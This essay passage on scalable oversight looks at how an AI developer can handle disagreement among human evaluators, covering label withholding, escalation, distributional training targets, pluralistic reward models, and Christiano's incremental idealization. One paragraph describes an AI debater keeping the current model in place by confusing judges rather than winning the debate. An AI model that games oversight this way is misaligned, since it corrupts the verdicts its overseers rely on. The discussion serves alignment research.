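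The two panels at least agree about which outcomes would be catastrophic, but one of Carlsmith's examples suggests that people might not agree even on that. He imagines people who come to regard time in a bliss-inducing machine as the highest good. As with the novel that turns its readers into egoists, it is unclear whether they have gained an insight or developed an addiction.

Suppose a companion chatbot has a milder effect of this kind and could reach a hundred million people. Reviewers who use it for a month think it is wonderful, while those who only read the research think it would do irreversible damage to human relationships, because hardly anyone who had used it would want to give it up. Letting the sceptics try it might change their minds, but they would regard the change as part of the problem. The company can't get an agreed verdict on whether the release would be catastrophic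 without first choosing between the procedures.

### Leaving out the disputed labels

During training, the company can withhold a label whenever its procedures disagree. The harm from doing this depends on which labels it withholds. The table gives invented figures for 10,000 questions, where coverage is the share of questions that keep their labels.

| Kind of question | Questions | Labels kept | Coverage |
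|---|---|---|---|
| Routine programming | 9,000 | 8,820 | 98% |
| Evidence about whether a model is safe | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,220 | 92% |

Total coverage is 92%, but the company has lost 60% of its labels about safety. If a mistake about safety does 100 times as much harm as a mistake about routine programming, it makes sense to count each safety question 100 times. Coverage is then (8,820 + 100 × 400) / (9,000 + 100 × 1,000), or about 45%.

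The 400 safety questions that keep their labels are probably the easiest ones. They might include plenty about papers with obvious arithmetic mistakes and hardly any about sets of papers that share a doubtful assumption. A model trained on them will still answer questions about such sets, but it will do so by extrapolating from the easy cases in a way that nobody has checked.

To prevent this, the company could train the model to reply that the question is disputed. But it then has to make sure that an AI system can't gain by causing disputes. Suppose the company keeps the current model running whenever its procedures disagree about a replacement. A debater who wants to keep the current model can then succeed without winning the debate, by confusing some of the judges.

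The company could escalate the 780 disputed questions in the example to experts with more time. At two days each, this would take one person about seven years. If the experts found an error or a missing fact in 500 of them, coverage would rise to 97%, which would be well worth the cost if many of the 500 were about safety. On the other 280, the experts' verdict might only add another opinion.

Escalation also takes time that an AI system in use may not have. Christiano's agent can't consult the judge while acting, because it can't wait for someone to review each step. A company can postpone a deployment for a month, but a car has to brake before anyone could review the decision.

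One possible remedy is to predict which cases people will dispute. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) describes a way to test such predictions. For a yes-or-no label, the model estimates the proportion of annotators who would say "yes". The researchers check whether the model is less certain on questions that divide people more, and whether its estimates match the real proportions.

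A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Suppose annotators split 50–50 on one question and 90–10 on another, and a model predicts 80–20 and 99–1. The model ranks the questions correctly by disagreement but underestimates the disagreement on both. A company that escalates its most disputed tenth of cases could still use the model. But if the company escalates every case with a predicted minority of at least 30%, it will miss the evenly split question.

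### Training on the spread of verdicts

The company can avoid discarding disputed cases by keeping all the verdicts on each one. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how people rate the severity of cyberbullying, gives an example in which three annotators call a comment mild, one calls it moderate and one severe. A majority vote records only "mild" and loses the other two judgments.

To keep them, a developer can use the proportions as the training target. Let p be the proportions of annotators who chose each label, and q the model's predicted probabilities. The usual training loss is

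−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ.

With the majority label, p is (1, 0, 0), and the loss is lowest when the model is certain that the comment is mild. With the full distribution, p is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the loss is lowest when q equals p. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that such models should normally be trained on the full distribution. They already produce probabilities, so a single label discards information they can represent.

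The method seems to preserve useful information. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* reports that a model giving the distribution of labels matched both men's and women's judgments better than one trained on majority labels, but the gap between the two groups stayed the same. That isn't surprising, since a pooled distribution doesn't record who gave which label.

Pooling the verdicts of different procedures has the same drawback, so the company should record which procedure gave each one.

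A distribution may also preserve some noise. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that annotators had to classify as hateful or merely offensive. It proposes that combining value judgments into one label makes models overconfident on the inputs where they should be least confident. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they tested only one boundary in one dataset with one family of models. Each post also had only three annotators, so a two-to-one split could mean that the annotators draw the line in different places or that one of them misread the post.

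Developers can apply the same idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. If half the raters give an answer 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5, its average score is 3, the same as an answer that everyone rates 3. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that produces a distribution of scores instead of one number. In a comparison with repeated human ratings, the more strongly an answer divided raters, the more often the reward model's distribution had several peaks.

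Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use several reward functions, each of which produces a different trained model. They choose the set so that the proportion of reward functions that score one answer above another matches the proportion of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer a blunt prognosis, for example, seven out of ten reward functions should score it higher. They prove that even a small set without outliers can represent varied preferences accurately.

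A company with ten such models could let each patient choose one, which might be better than forcing the same manner on everybody. But it has to make a single decision about whether to deploy a possibly dangerous model, because it can't deploy it for the 70% of reviewers who approve and hold it back for the rest. It could follow the majority, which brings back the single label, or pick a verdict at random, which leaves a serious decision to chance.

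Averaging the two panels' estimates also requires choosing a method. The ordinary average of 0.27% and 4.8% is about 2.5%, while averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 1.2%. Both exceed the company's 1% limit, so it would reject the model either way, but under a 2% limit the two averages would lead to opposite decisions. If the company instead passes both estimates to its board, the board still has to decide.

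The proportions also depend on which procedures the company includes. If study and debate lead to approval of an assessment while the assistant and the panel lead to rejection, the split is 50–50. Adding two slightly different versions of the debate that also lead to approval raises the approval share to 67%. Training on the distribution therefore still requires somebody to decide how much each procedure counts.

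### Improving the overseer in small steps

The last approach changes the overseer instead of the labels. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposes that people could improve their position through "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next." The commenter is almost certainly Paul Christiano, because he links to an earlier piece of his own that Carlsmith calls "your 2012 post" in his reply, and Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) is a detailed proposal of the same kind.

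His comment responds to Carlsmith's worry that a procedure can easily win approval from the people it has changed. Under the proposal, the current reviewer has to approve each change before it happens. She might first ask for another week with the ten papers, then for an assistant that checks their citations. With the assistant's help, she could consider whether to trust a stronger one. Someone who wanted to brainwash her under these rules would need her permission while she could still refuse.

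Christiano doesn't expect this to settle everything. He recommends it for people who are badly placed to work out what is good, for instance because they are busy fending off a catastrophe or competing with one another. A few steps might fix the most urgent problems, but after that people would face hard questions about which idealizations are best, and eventually about what is good. Carlsmith replies that this version of idealization seems reasonable, and that he would defer to it over his present self.

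Someone who approves every step may still dislike where the steps lead. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light around. This self can explain the appeal only as "kind of like happiness". If Carlsmith became this self in a thousand steps, each self might endorse the next, even though the original would have much preferred a world of happy puppies. The company could also ask the original reviewer to approve the final result, but she may not understand it well enough to judge.

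The early steps of a procedure may matter most. In 2012, Christiano proposed defining an AI system's goal by what a hypothetical person would conclude with unlimited computing power in a simulated environment. In a LessWrong discussion of the idea, *formalizing value extrapolation*, one commenter objected that the person would have to create that environment from scratch, so early decisions about it could influence all the later ones. The commenter allowed that the result might still be good enough. Christiano claimed only that the proposal wasn't obviously terrible, and didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

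In his comment on Carlsmith's essay, he also concedes that even steps that seem simple involve value judgments. A person has conflicting desires, and different ways of improving her position may strengthen different ones. He thinks the problem is more obvious for groups, because early steps can fundamentally change a group's balance of power.

For example, suppose a panel of twelve favours a blunt prognosis by seven votes to five. All twelve agree that they should know more about dying patients, so they add three hospice nurses, who happen to prefer a gentler approach. The panel now favours the gentle answer by eight to seven, and the new majority will choose the next improvement. If they had instead added three patients who wished they had heard the truth sooner, the panel would have favoured the blunt answer by ten to five. Both additions are reasonable, and the original panel might have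 approved either.

Small steps can also become hard to reverse. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, an essay about society's long-term future, warns that the world could commit to a minimal set of norms and then drift into a much deeper lock-in that nobody planned. The company could face a smaller version of this problem. If reviewers rely on each AI assistant to help them approve its successor, there may soon be nobody who can do the job without one.

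The company could guard against this by paying a few reviewers to keep working the original way and comparing their verdicts with the assisted reviewers' on a sample of questions. If the two groups disagree about whether a function can overflow, the company can run the code, but if they disagree about how to tell a patient that she is dying, it will have to decide whether the assisted reviewers have learned something or just changed their values.
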